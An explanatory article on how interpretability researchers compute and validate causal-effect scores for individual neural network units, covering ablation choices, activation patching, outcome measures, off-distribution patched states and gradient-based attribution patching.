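# Causal-effect scores for neural network units: how to compute them and test them across datasets and architectures

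## Units, interventions and causal effects

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each made up of many small units. A unit's causal-effect score measures how much the output changes when someone switches that unit off, or forces it to take another value, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. These scores belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies how trained networks compute their outputs.

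In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They switched off the 512 units of its last convolutional layer one at a time and recorded how well the network could still separate a given scene from all the others. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts were active on snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off those four together lowered ski-resort accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and switching off the top 20 lowered it to 53.5% (chance is 50%), while accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed (53.3% to 52.6%). When the researchers kept only those 20 and switched off the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7%. They ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on held-out images, so the ranking was not fitted to the test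 images.

Researchers use such scores to choose which parts of a network to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons are enough to control a language model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. The scores also guide pruning, the deletion of parts that contribute little. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces pruning for readability back to the late 1980s, when people cut networks down until they could inspect what was left by hand. Researchers also use the scores to edit networks. Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units associated with trees in a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the network filled in the parts of buildings the trees had hidden. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing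 and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used scores to correct image classifiers' errors and to make a classifier "forget" a whole class, without further training.

### What counts as a unit

A unit is one internal component that a researcher can change on its own. In a convolutional network, a design long used for images, the usual unit is a filter, a small block of weights that the network slides across the image, computing one number at each position. A unit's activation is the value it takes on a given input, so a filter's activation is a map of these numbers. Bau and colleagues switched a filter off by setting its entire map to zero, without retraining the network afterwards.

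Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between the positions of a text, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process the vector at each position separately. An MLP layer expands that vector into a longer one, h, and then maps h back to the original width. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, follows a common convention and defines a neuron as a single entry of h. The layer's output is then a sum with one term per neuron,

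output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is a fixed vector of weights that belongs to neuron i. Setting hᵢ to zero deletes one term and leaves the other terms as they were. The Gemma, Qwen and Llama families of language models use a gated variant, which *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) writes out neuron by neuron: hᵢ = σ(gᵢ) · uᵢ, where gᵢ and uᵢ are two separate weighted sums of the layer's input and σ is a fixed nonlinear function.

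Shah and colleagues intervene on weights instead of activations. Each row of a layer's weight matrix holds the weights used to compute one output dimension. They ablate a row by setting all its weights to zero, so that the output dimension no longer depends on the input. In a gated MLP, this can switch off a neuron. Both usual choices of σ give zero at zero, so if the layer has no bias terms, zeroing the row that computes gᵢ or the row that computes uᵢ makes hᵢ zero.

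But many weight rows are not MLP neurons. Shah and colleagues count 82,944 rows in a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) with 12 blocks, or 6,912 per block. Given that model's standard dimensions, only 3,072 rows per block produce entries of h. The rest produce coordinates inside the attention layer or coordinates of the attention and MLP layers' outputs. In the study's two convolutional networks, the units are filters, 2,306 in one and 22,720 in the other.

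Authors use "neuron" for filters, MLP entries and rows alike because each belongs to a finite list that comes with the network, and a researcher can change the items one at a time. Directions that mix many neurons are not on the list, because someone has to learn the mixing weights first. Mueller and colleagues apply the word to any "basis-aligned direction", meaning any single coordinate of a vector that the network computes. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) extends it to single coordinates of the output of an attention head, one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a broader definition that counts any scalar function of the input as a unit. This includes learned directions but excludes attention heads, whose output is a vector. Much of the recent causal evidence concerns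 heads or edges (connections between components), and those results may not hold for single neurons.

A neuron in a language model has a separate value at every position in the text, so "switching off neuron 12" doesn't specify which positions to change. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* zeroes its coordinates at every position. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) computes a score at each position and keeps the largest. Scores from these two methods are not directly comparable, even for the same neuron.

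### Setting a unit's value

In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, a structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from its direct causes and outside noise. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, show that a feedforward network already has this form. The variables are the neurons, each neuron's direct causes are the neurons in the layer below, the trained weights determine the functions, and outside influences enter only through the input.

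An intervention replaces one of those functions with a constant. The operation, written do(unit = value), cuts the unit off from its causes, sets it to the value, and recomputes everything downstream. This differs from selecting the inputs on which the unit already has that value. Suppose an early unit drives both a later unit and the output, by separate routes. The later unit will then predict the output well, but forcing it to another value may not change the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of chatbots that refuse harmful requests. A layer's activations may predict refusal accurately only because earlier layers encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. Observing that association is therefore not enough to support a claim about what an edit would do, which requires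 an intervention.

Researchers can read and overwrite every variable in an artificial neural network, and few other objects of study allow interventions so freely. Neuroscientists would like to know how neurons carry the influence of a stimulus through to behaviour, but they record only a tiny proportion of the neurons in a brain. Any correlation they find between stimulus and behaviour could therefore be due to neurons that nobody recorded, as Jones and Kording (2019) point out in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*.

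Early work did not make full use of this freedom. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) built a causal model whose variables were the filters of a convolutional network. They first considered the textbook formula for an intervention, which sums over every combination of values of a variable's causes. For a filter with 256 others feeding into it, that means about 10⁷⁷ combinations, even if each can only be "high" or "low". So they reduced each filter's map to one number, fitted regressions that predict each filter from the layer before, and used the fitted model to answer their causal questions. The fitted model's accuracy was close to the original's for one network (90.2% against 91%) but much lower for another (72.7% against 92.4%). Overwriting the unit in the network itself and running the network forward requires neither the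 sum nor the fitted model.

### Average, total, direct and indirect effects

For a variable x that is either 0 or 1, the average causal effect on an outcome y is

E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)],

where E stands for the average over cases. Activations usually vary continuously, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare E[y | do(x = α)], for a chosen value α, with a baseline. Their baseline is the average of the same quantity over all values of α between the lowest and the highest that x can take.

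The x in their work is an input neuron, such as a pixel. They first collapse the hidden layers into a single function from inputs to outputs, so hidden units receive no scores. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call scores for parts of the input "feature attribution" and scores for parts of the network "component attribution", and they show that the two share most of their techniques. The formula also applies directly to hidden units, with x as the unit's activation and the average taken over the inputs fed to the network.

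An average causal effect can hide large differences between individual effects. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the toy function y = ab. Moving a from 2 to 3 raises y by 5 when b is 5 and by 100 when b is 100. These increases are individual causal effects, and their average depends entirely on the values of b in the sample.

A researcher may also want to know how much of the effect of a change in the input passes through a particular unit. Influence can then take two routes:

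input → unit → output

input → rest of the network → output

The tools for separating direct and indirect effects come from medicine and the social sciences. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland addressed the problem in 1992, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gave the definitions that network researchers now use. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin to treat them. The aspirin has its own effect on the disease, so the drug affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

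Write x₀ for the original input and x₁ for the changed one, Z(x) for the value the unit takes on input x, and Y(x, z) for the output on input x with the unit forced to z. Each of the following differences starts from the ordinary run on x₀, and the published effects are averages over many cases:

- Total effect: Y(x₁, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀)). Change the input and let everything follow.
- Natural direct effect: Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀)). Change the input but hold the unit at its old value.
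- Natural indirect effect: Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀)). Keep the old input but give the unit the value it takes on the new one.

The direct and indirect effects are hard to measure in patients. One would have to learn how much aspirin a person takes under treatment and then observe the same person untreated, and Pearl notes that such repeated tests are rarely feasible. In a network, recording Z(x₁) takes one extra run. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, where they applied the definitions to language models, with neurons and attention heads in place of aspirin.

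Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but they need not in nonlinear models such as neural networks. In his example, a patient takes aspirin if and only if treated with a drug, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. Treatment cures this patient, so the total effect is as large as it can be. Yet the direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the indirect effect is zero because aspirin does nothing without the drug. A unit in the aspirin's position would therefore have an indirect effect of zero, even though holding it at its old value on the changed input would remove the entire response. Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from x₁ back to x₀. Whether a unit looks important can therefore depend on which input is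 used as the starting point.

The term "indirect effect" has since been used in other ways. Mueller and colleagues define it as the output measure on a normal run minus the same measure after do(unit = z₂), where z₂ may be taken from another input, averaged over many inputs, or set to zero. This definition includes plain ablation, which has no second input and therefore no input change whose effect could be mediated. It also reverses Pearl's order of subtraction, so a unit that supports the behaviour gets a positive score. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to input features, where it means the influence of one feature on the output through other features, as when socioeconomic status affects income through education.

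### One input and many inputs

For a fixed network, input, unit, position, replacement value and output measure, the causal effect is the difference in the output measure between two runs of the network. If the computation has no random step, this difference is exact up to rounding, so it doesn't need a statistical test.

It also answers a very narrow question. *FlyHack* (2026), which scores connections rather than units in a model of the fly's visual system, treats replacement by zero, by an average and by a value from another input as distinct causal questions.

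*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* scores a coordinate by how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls when the coordinate is set to zero, averaged over prompts. This score is uncertain because the prompts are a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different number. In statistical terms, the estimand is the quantity we want to know, here the average effect over all prompts of the relevant kind. The estimator is the procedure that approximates it from data, here the mean over the prompts collected. If the n prompts are independent and the individual effects have standard deviation s, the standard error of the mean is s/√n. A unit with large effects on a few prompts and none on the rest will therefore have a noisy score even in a fairly large sample. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*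 (2025) both argue, for reasons like these, that interpretability results need measures of uncertainty, as results in any other empirical science do.

Approximating a causal effect can introduce an error that collecting more prompts does not remove. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* defines the causal effect of a neuron as the probability of an output with the neuron at its actual value n, minus the probability with the neuron set to zero. Computing this exactly takes a separate run for every neuron, and large models have millions. The study therefore multiplies n by the slope of the probability with respect to the neuron, which is exact only if the probability changes linearly between zero and n.

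According to Joshi and colleagues, even a precise average shows only that intervening on a component changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. It does not show that the component is the only one that could do so, or that the effect will appear on new kinds of prompt. They compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them, and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

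Anyone who computes a unit score, or relies on a published one, has to settle exactly what the score measures, how well the procedure estimates that quantity, and how far the result holds for other data, networks and tasks.

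## Choosing the intervention, the comparison input and the outcome

Take an invented network whose input x is either 0 or 2, equally often. It has three units: A is always 5, B equals x, and C equals 3x. The output is

y = A + B + 4·min(C, 1),

so the last term contributes at most 4, which it reaches once C is 1. At x = 2 the units take the values 5, 2 and 6, and y is 11. The table shows how far y drops at x = 2 when a researcher overwrites one unit and leaves the other two alone.

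| Replacement value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| The unit's mean (5, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The unit's value at x = 0 (5, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different effects. Zero ablation shows how much of the output depends on the unit producing anything. A ranks first because y includes its 5, even though A carries no information about x.

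Mean ablation fixes the unit at its average and measures how much the output falls at this input. B ranks first, and C scores zero because its mean, 3, is still above the threshold, so the last term stays at 4.

Patching from x = 0 shows which units account for the difference in output between the two inputs. The output is 5 at x = 0, so the difference is 6, and C accounts for 4 of it.

The first row applies when the goal is to delete a unit outright. The second row applies when the deleted unit's average can be added back as a constant, but it should also be checked at x = 0, where fixing C at 3 raises y by 4. The third row applies when the goal is to learn how the network tells the inputs apart.

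### Replacing a unit with a constant

Zero is the easiest replacement because it requires no data. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of circuits (sets of components said to carry out a task), uses zero ablation in its main experiments. It acknowledges that zero is "an arbitrary value to the model" and repeats the experiments with mean ablation.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, splits a head's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The researchers still chose zero ablation because the forms of mean ablation they could run barely separated one group of heads from another. They interpreted a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on those heads when nothing replaces them.

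In networks trained with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. But Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that dropout also encourages a network to spread the same computation over many units. Retraining a network with dropout therefore changes the computation one wanted to study.

The mean depends on which inputs and text positions go into it. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each position over 20,000 prompts. They pool the late positions because only the longest prompt reaches the last ones, and a mean taken over a single prompt identifies that prompt. They leave the start-of-text marker alone, since its activations are the same for every input and attention heads may rely on it.

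Li and Janson's own proposal is to search for the constant that does the least damage. For a unit A with replacement value a, they choose

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X with A = a), M(X) ) ],

where M(X) is the network's ordinary output on input X and L is a loss that measures how far the altered output departs from it. The search starts at the mean and improves the constant by gradient descent. They call this optimal ablation.

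They reason that overwriting a unit can make the output worse in two ways. It deletes the information the unit carried about the input. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network may then process the input as though it were a different one, or receive signals that contradict each other. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on one unit to choose between two answers. If the unit's information is deleted, a sensible output is 50% for each answer, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the unit instead takes its value from an input with the other answer, the network assigns the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

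Zero, the mean and the unit's value on a random input are all independent of the current input, so replacing the unit's value with any of them removes all the information it carried about the current input. Any difference in loss between them must come from spoofing. No such replacement can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because the expected loss of a random replacement is the average of the losses for the constants it is drawn from, and that average can't be lower than the smallest of them.

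In the invented network, if the loss is squared error averaged over both inputs, the best constant for C is 0.5. It adds 2 to y where the true contribution is 0 or 4, so the error is 2 on each input and the loss is 4. Using C's mean gives a loss of 8. B's best constant is its mean, with a loss of 1, and A's is 5, with no loss. The mean is always the best constant when the loss is squared error and the rest of the network responds linearly to the unit, but the threshold on C makes the response nonlinear.

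Li and Janson compared the methods on 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should answer "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under random replacement. By their argument, most of the loss that the older methods measured on this task came from spoofing.

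The component ranking from optimal ablation was also the closest to the one produced by patching from a matched input, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This agreement is reassuring only if patching is itself reliable, and none of the 156 components was a single neuron. Li and Janson also note that a unit that normally sends strong, exact information may have no neutral value, and that the optimised constant may bring into use a mechanism that the network did not rely on before. The method also needs a separate optimisation for each unit, which takes a lot of computation when a model has millions of them.

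### Taking the value from another input

A unit's value on a randomly chosen input is at least one that the unit actually takes. In the invented network, a random input is 0 half the time, so at x = 2 the average drop is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

In language models, two random texts usually differ in almost every word, and a unit's value at a given position depends on the words around it. Li and Janson found that random replacement did relatively little damage on a task with one sentence template and much more on indirect object identification, which has several. Much of the damage can therefore come from sentence mismatches unrelated to the behaviour under study.

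A matched counterfactual input avoids this by changing one thing and keeping the rest. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, and patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian shows where it handles the language. A pair of prompts that changes "in the city of" to "in the country of" shows where the model selects which fact to recall.

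A component that both prompts use in the same way scores zero, even if the model needs it. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't find the components that determine that the answer is a country. Unit A scores zero in the third row of the table for the same reason.

A matched value also pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero, mean and counterfactual replacement on the top 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Counterfactual replacement lowered accuracy most, because it is "not merely uninformative but actively misleading". Applying it to the neurons selected for language tasks lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on those tasks and 0.4 points on others. Such a drop reflects both the loss of the right information and the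 addition of wrong information, so it shouldn't be compared directly with a drop under mean ablation.

Some behaviours have no good matched input. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so patching position by position replaces "city" with "a" and "in" with "city". Li and Janson find the same problem with reordered sentences and with misspelt words, which split into different tokens. They also note that a matched input shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement value may contain useful information about the original input.

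Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They worked with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. Write a for a neuron's value on the clean input, a′ for its value on the partner, and m for the midpoint between them. A replacement value v then has the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

The dose λ is +1 at the clean value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value. Suppose a neuron is 10 on a true statement and 9 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives λ = −19 and moves the neuron ten times as far as swapping in the partner's value would. Mean ablation lands near the midpoint on average, but its dose can also be very large for a pair whose two values are close. The dose under zero and mean ablation therefore depends on each pair's values, so averaging the effects over prompts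 combines interventions of very different strengths.

### Breaking the behaviour or restoring it

Given a clean and a counterfactual input, a researcher can patch in two directions. In noising, they run the network on the clean input, replace a unit's activation with its value from the counterfactual input, and check whether the output gets worse. In denoising, they run the network on the counterfactual input, insert the unit's clean value, and check whether the output recovers. Each measures Pearl's natural indirect effect from a different starting input, and the two results can differ in a nonlinear network.

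Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how noising and denoising differ. If a behaviour needs both of two units (an AND gate), noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other still has its counterfactual value. If either unit is enough by itself (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it. Noising therefore tests whether a unit is necessary to keep the behaviour on the clean input, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

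Here, "sufficient" means only that denoising a component by itself restores the answer, even if the mechanism includes other components. In another of their examples, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer reads both words and produces the answer. Denoising that neuron alone restores the answer because its clean value contains the result of everything before it. The head is equally part of the mechanism, but denoising it alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing.

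*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score chatbot answers, includes this advice in its documentation. It recommends noising to find components that must stay intact, denoising to find components that can change the verdict on their own, and zero ablation when no matched pair is available.

### Noise as a replacement, and the 2023 comparison

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a way to corrupt an input without writing a second one. They added Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the key words, then restored components one at a time and checked whether the right answer returned.

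Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this noising method with replacing the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the word vectors. They restored attention heads and MLP layers, not single neurons.

Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Meng and colleagues had reported that facts are recalled in the early-to-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda also saw a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but it almost vanished when they swapped words instead. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under swapping. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, swapping gave the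 sharper results.

They then studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had worked out the roles of particular heads. Over 500 prompts, noise and swapping identified different sets of heads. The heads that copy the answer normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping kept this pattern with the names exchanged, while noise split the attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21.

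Restoring the heads that control the copying fully recovered the preference for the right name after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but recovered only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda took this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. The attention figures support this interpretation, though the experiment covers one task in one small model.

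They recommended swapping words wherever possible and using noise otherwise. They also advised trying several choices of words to corrupt. Changing the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the three answer-copying heads, while changing the two names at their first mention revealed all three with almost every technique. They advised restoring single layers before groups, because restoring three, five or ten layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as summing the layers' separate effects did. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and they tested only restoration.

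Later researchers still preferred matched inputs, but Heimersheim and Nanda reported a year later that noise was no longer used much. Noise slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues chose can leave the model still able to answer. Heimersheim and Nanda's main addition was to distinguish noising from denoising, which the 2023 experiments had not settled. Researchers also still use zero and mean ablation, especially where no matched pair exists.

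### The outcome measure

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a number called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. The outcome of an intervention can be the change in one answer's probability, in the gap between two logits, or in a loss, or it can be whether the answer is still right.

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logits come closer to a common unit for comparing components, because a transformer adds up the components' contributions before computing the logits. Accuracy is cruder than probability, because a component that helps without making the answer correct gets no credit, while the one that makes it correct gets full credit.

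Probability also can't fall below zero, so it can hide units that work against the right answer, as two heads in GPT-2 small do on indirect object identification. In Zhang and Nanda's swapped prompts, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 before any restoration, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads scored −0.022, just short of the detection threshold of about −0.027. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all the names with random ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and the measure missed both heads, although the logit difference still detected them.

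The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. A component that raises the logits of all names equally leaves it unchanged, so the measure is specific to the choice between names. Zhang and Nanda divide the restored amount by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. This makes scores comparable across prompts but inflates them when that gap is small.

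The logit difference can also mislead, because on a counterfactual input the model strongly prefers the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model lowers that answer's logit, which looks like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two answers separately. They still trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, as Zhang and Nanda had recommended.

Ahmad and colleagues use a version of it for single neurons. They average the logits for several spellings of "true" and for several spellings of "false", then take the difference, so the result doesn't depend on a capital letter or a leading space. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing the value of one neuron in layer 18 with its value from the partner statement cut the combined gap on true and false statements by 53%, from 7.78 to 3.67.

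A loss suits questions about the whole output, which can be compared with the network's original output or with the correct labels. Li and Janson compare it with the original output, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This needs fewer prompts, because each supplies a full distribution instead of a single correct word. But the divergence is never negative, so a unit that helps and a unit that hinders both score above zero. Loss against the correct labels distinguishes them, though it can miss a unit that alters the network's answers without making them better or worse on average.

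### Signed and absolute averages

Scores at single inputs still have to be combined. Suppose we patch the invented network both ways, from 0 into 2 and from 2 into 0. Patching C lowers y by 4 in the first case and raises it by 4 in the second. The signed effects average to zero for every unit, while the absolute effects average to 0, 2 and 4 for A, B and C.

*AblateCell* (2026), a system that removes components from models of biological cells, measures a component's importance as the absolute value of the change in the model's overall performance score. This treats harmful and helpful components alike, but because it takes the absolute value only after effects are combined into the overall score, it misses effects that cancel each other out.

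Alternatively, the outcome can be oriented before averaging. Ahmad and colleagues subtract "false" from "true" on true statements and "true" from "false" on false ones, so that a positive effect always means support for the correct verdict. If the invented network is meant to give a high y at x = 2 and a low y at x = 0, we can do the same by replacing y with −y at x = 0. The signed averages become 0, 2 and 4, and a unit that pushed y in the wrong direction would now have a negative average.

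Averaging absolute effects remains useful when no direction counts as correct, or when the question is only whether a unit has any influence. But when replacement values are drawn at random, positive and negative fluctuations don't cancel, so a unit whose average effect is zero still gets a positive score.

### Interventions that create unnatural states

The invented network has only two internal states, (5, 0, 0) and (5, 2, 6). Patching B from x = 0 into x = 2 creates a third, (5, 0, 6), which no input produces. If the network behaves oddly in such a state, the score may reflect behavior that plays no part in its normal operation.

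Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is general. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and therefore outside the disc. Swapping coordinates always gives a natural state only if every combination of the neurons' individual natural values is itself natural. The only convex shapes that meet this condition are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

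They also measured how far three methods moved states in large language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, rebuilding a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that represents them with a few active features at a time), and patching learned directions. All three produced states further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. The evidence for single-neuron patching is the proof, since these measurements did not include that method.

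Li and Janson had already accepted that nearly every internal intervention creates an unseen combination of values, because a neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, and the intervention changes that neuron alone. They conclude that unfamiliarity alone is not a reason to object to a state. An unfamiliar state does no harm if later layers respond to it as they would to the original, and a natural value can still give them wrong information about the input. Their own optimised constant for C is 0.5, a value C never takes.

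Grant and colleagues agree that some departures are harmless. If a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 has no effect, since W(h + v) = Wh. They call a change behaviourally null if the later computation gives the same output with and without it on all the states considered. Changing C from 6 to 3 at x = 2 is null for y. Such a change is harmless to a claim about the output, but it could still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer whose values changed.

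One of their harmful cases involves a single neuron. Four neurons feed the score

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and the network decides by the sign of y. On every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and the decision rests on h₃ and h₄. One input gives the state (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. Patching the second neuron from the latter into the former gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1. The decision flips to the other input's answer, just as it would if the second neuron carried the decision.

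Changing that neuron alone flips the output, so its causal effect is real, but this doesn't show that the network normally produces its output this way. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in trained networks, so the example shows that a clean patching result can mislead, but not how often it does.

They describe two further dangers. An intervention may activate a hidden pathway, a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs of the relevant kind. In their example, adding the average difference between two classes flips the answer partly by activating such a unit. An intervention may also cause a dormant change, which looks harmless in the contexts tested but alters the output in others. When they add a context signal to the same toy network, the patched state gives the intended class if the signal is below 0.75 and an unrelated class if it is above 0.75. No natural state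 gives the unrelated class unless the signal exceeds 1.

The Counterfactual Latent loss is a proposed addition to methods that learn which directions to patch, and is meant to keep patched states close to natural ones. For each intervention, it takes the average of natural states that have the intended combination of properties, and during training it penalises the distance between the patched state and this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering the accuracy of the interventions.

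On an artificial task, training with a modified penalty alone reduced the measured departure from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy went from 0.997 to 0.999. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues say that smaller departures don't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

A fixed neuron has no direction to learn, so the penalty can't be applied to an ordinary unit score. Researchers can still follow their advice to report how far patched states depart from natural ones and to repeat the intervention in different contexts. They also sketch an approximate test, which fits a flat surface through the natural states nearest to the patched one and moves the patched state onto that surface. If the output stays the same, the departure probably did not produce the effect. The test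 can still miss dormant changes, which appear only in untested contexts.

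## Computing scores for thousands of units

Scoring units exactly requires one run of the network for every unit and every pair of inputs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron values when Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads one prompt of 1,024 tokens, with one value for each neuron at each text position. Patching each neuron at all positions at once would still take about 2.6 million runs for one pair of prompts, and an average score needs many pairs.

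Gradient-based estimates need only a few runs per pair. Their errors follow patterns, so researchers can often predict which ones are unreliable.

### Attribution patching

Write M(a) for the output measure as a function of one unit's activation, with the input fixed and everything after the unit recomputed. Let a be the unit's value on the clean input and a + δ its value on the counterfactual input. Patching changes the output measure by M(a + δ) − M(a), which a Taylor expansion writes as

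M(a + δ) − M(a) = M′(a)·δ + ½·M″(a)·δ² + …

Here M′ is the slope of M and M″ is its curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

estimated effect = M′(a)·δ

One forward pass on each of the two inputs records a and δ for every unit. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives M′(a) for every unit, so three passes replace billions. Researchers who pruned image networks used the same approximation in 2016 and 2017, and Neel Nanda proposed it for activation patching in 2022.

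When there is no counterfactual input, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) estimates the effect of zero ablation in the same way, as −a·M′(a). The linear approximation then usually has to hold over a larger change in activation.

Attribution patching can fail badly, as it does for unit C of the invented network, which adds 4·min(C, 1) to the output. Patching C from its clean value, 6, to its counterfactual value, 0, lowers the output by 4. Attribution patching estimates this drop by multiplying the slope by the change in C, which is 6. The slope is 0 at the clean value, which gives an estimate of 0, and 4 at the counterfactual value, which gives 24. Unit B's contribution is linear, so using the slope at either value gives the correct answer, 2.

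### Saturation and cancellation

Unit C scores zero because of saturation, which means that the unit matters but small changes from its clean value have no effect. Kramár and colleagues found this mostly in attention. An attention head compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at other positions, and the softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. If one weight is already close to 1, nudging the query hardly changes the weights, even though replacing the query could move the attention to another word.

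The fix recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

For MLP neurons, a remedy that takes less compute is to use the neuron's value after the activation function (the fixed nonlinear function) instead of before it, as Kramár and colleagues do. The estimate improves because it no longer approximates the activation function by a straight line. In an ungated MLP, an exact patch has the same effect either way.

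Errors caused by cancellation are harder to repair. Suppose a unit raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is ten times too small and makes the unit look unimportant.

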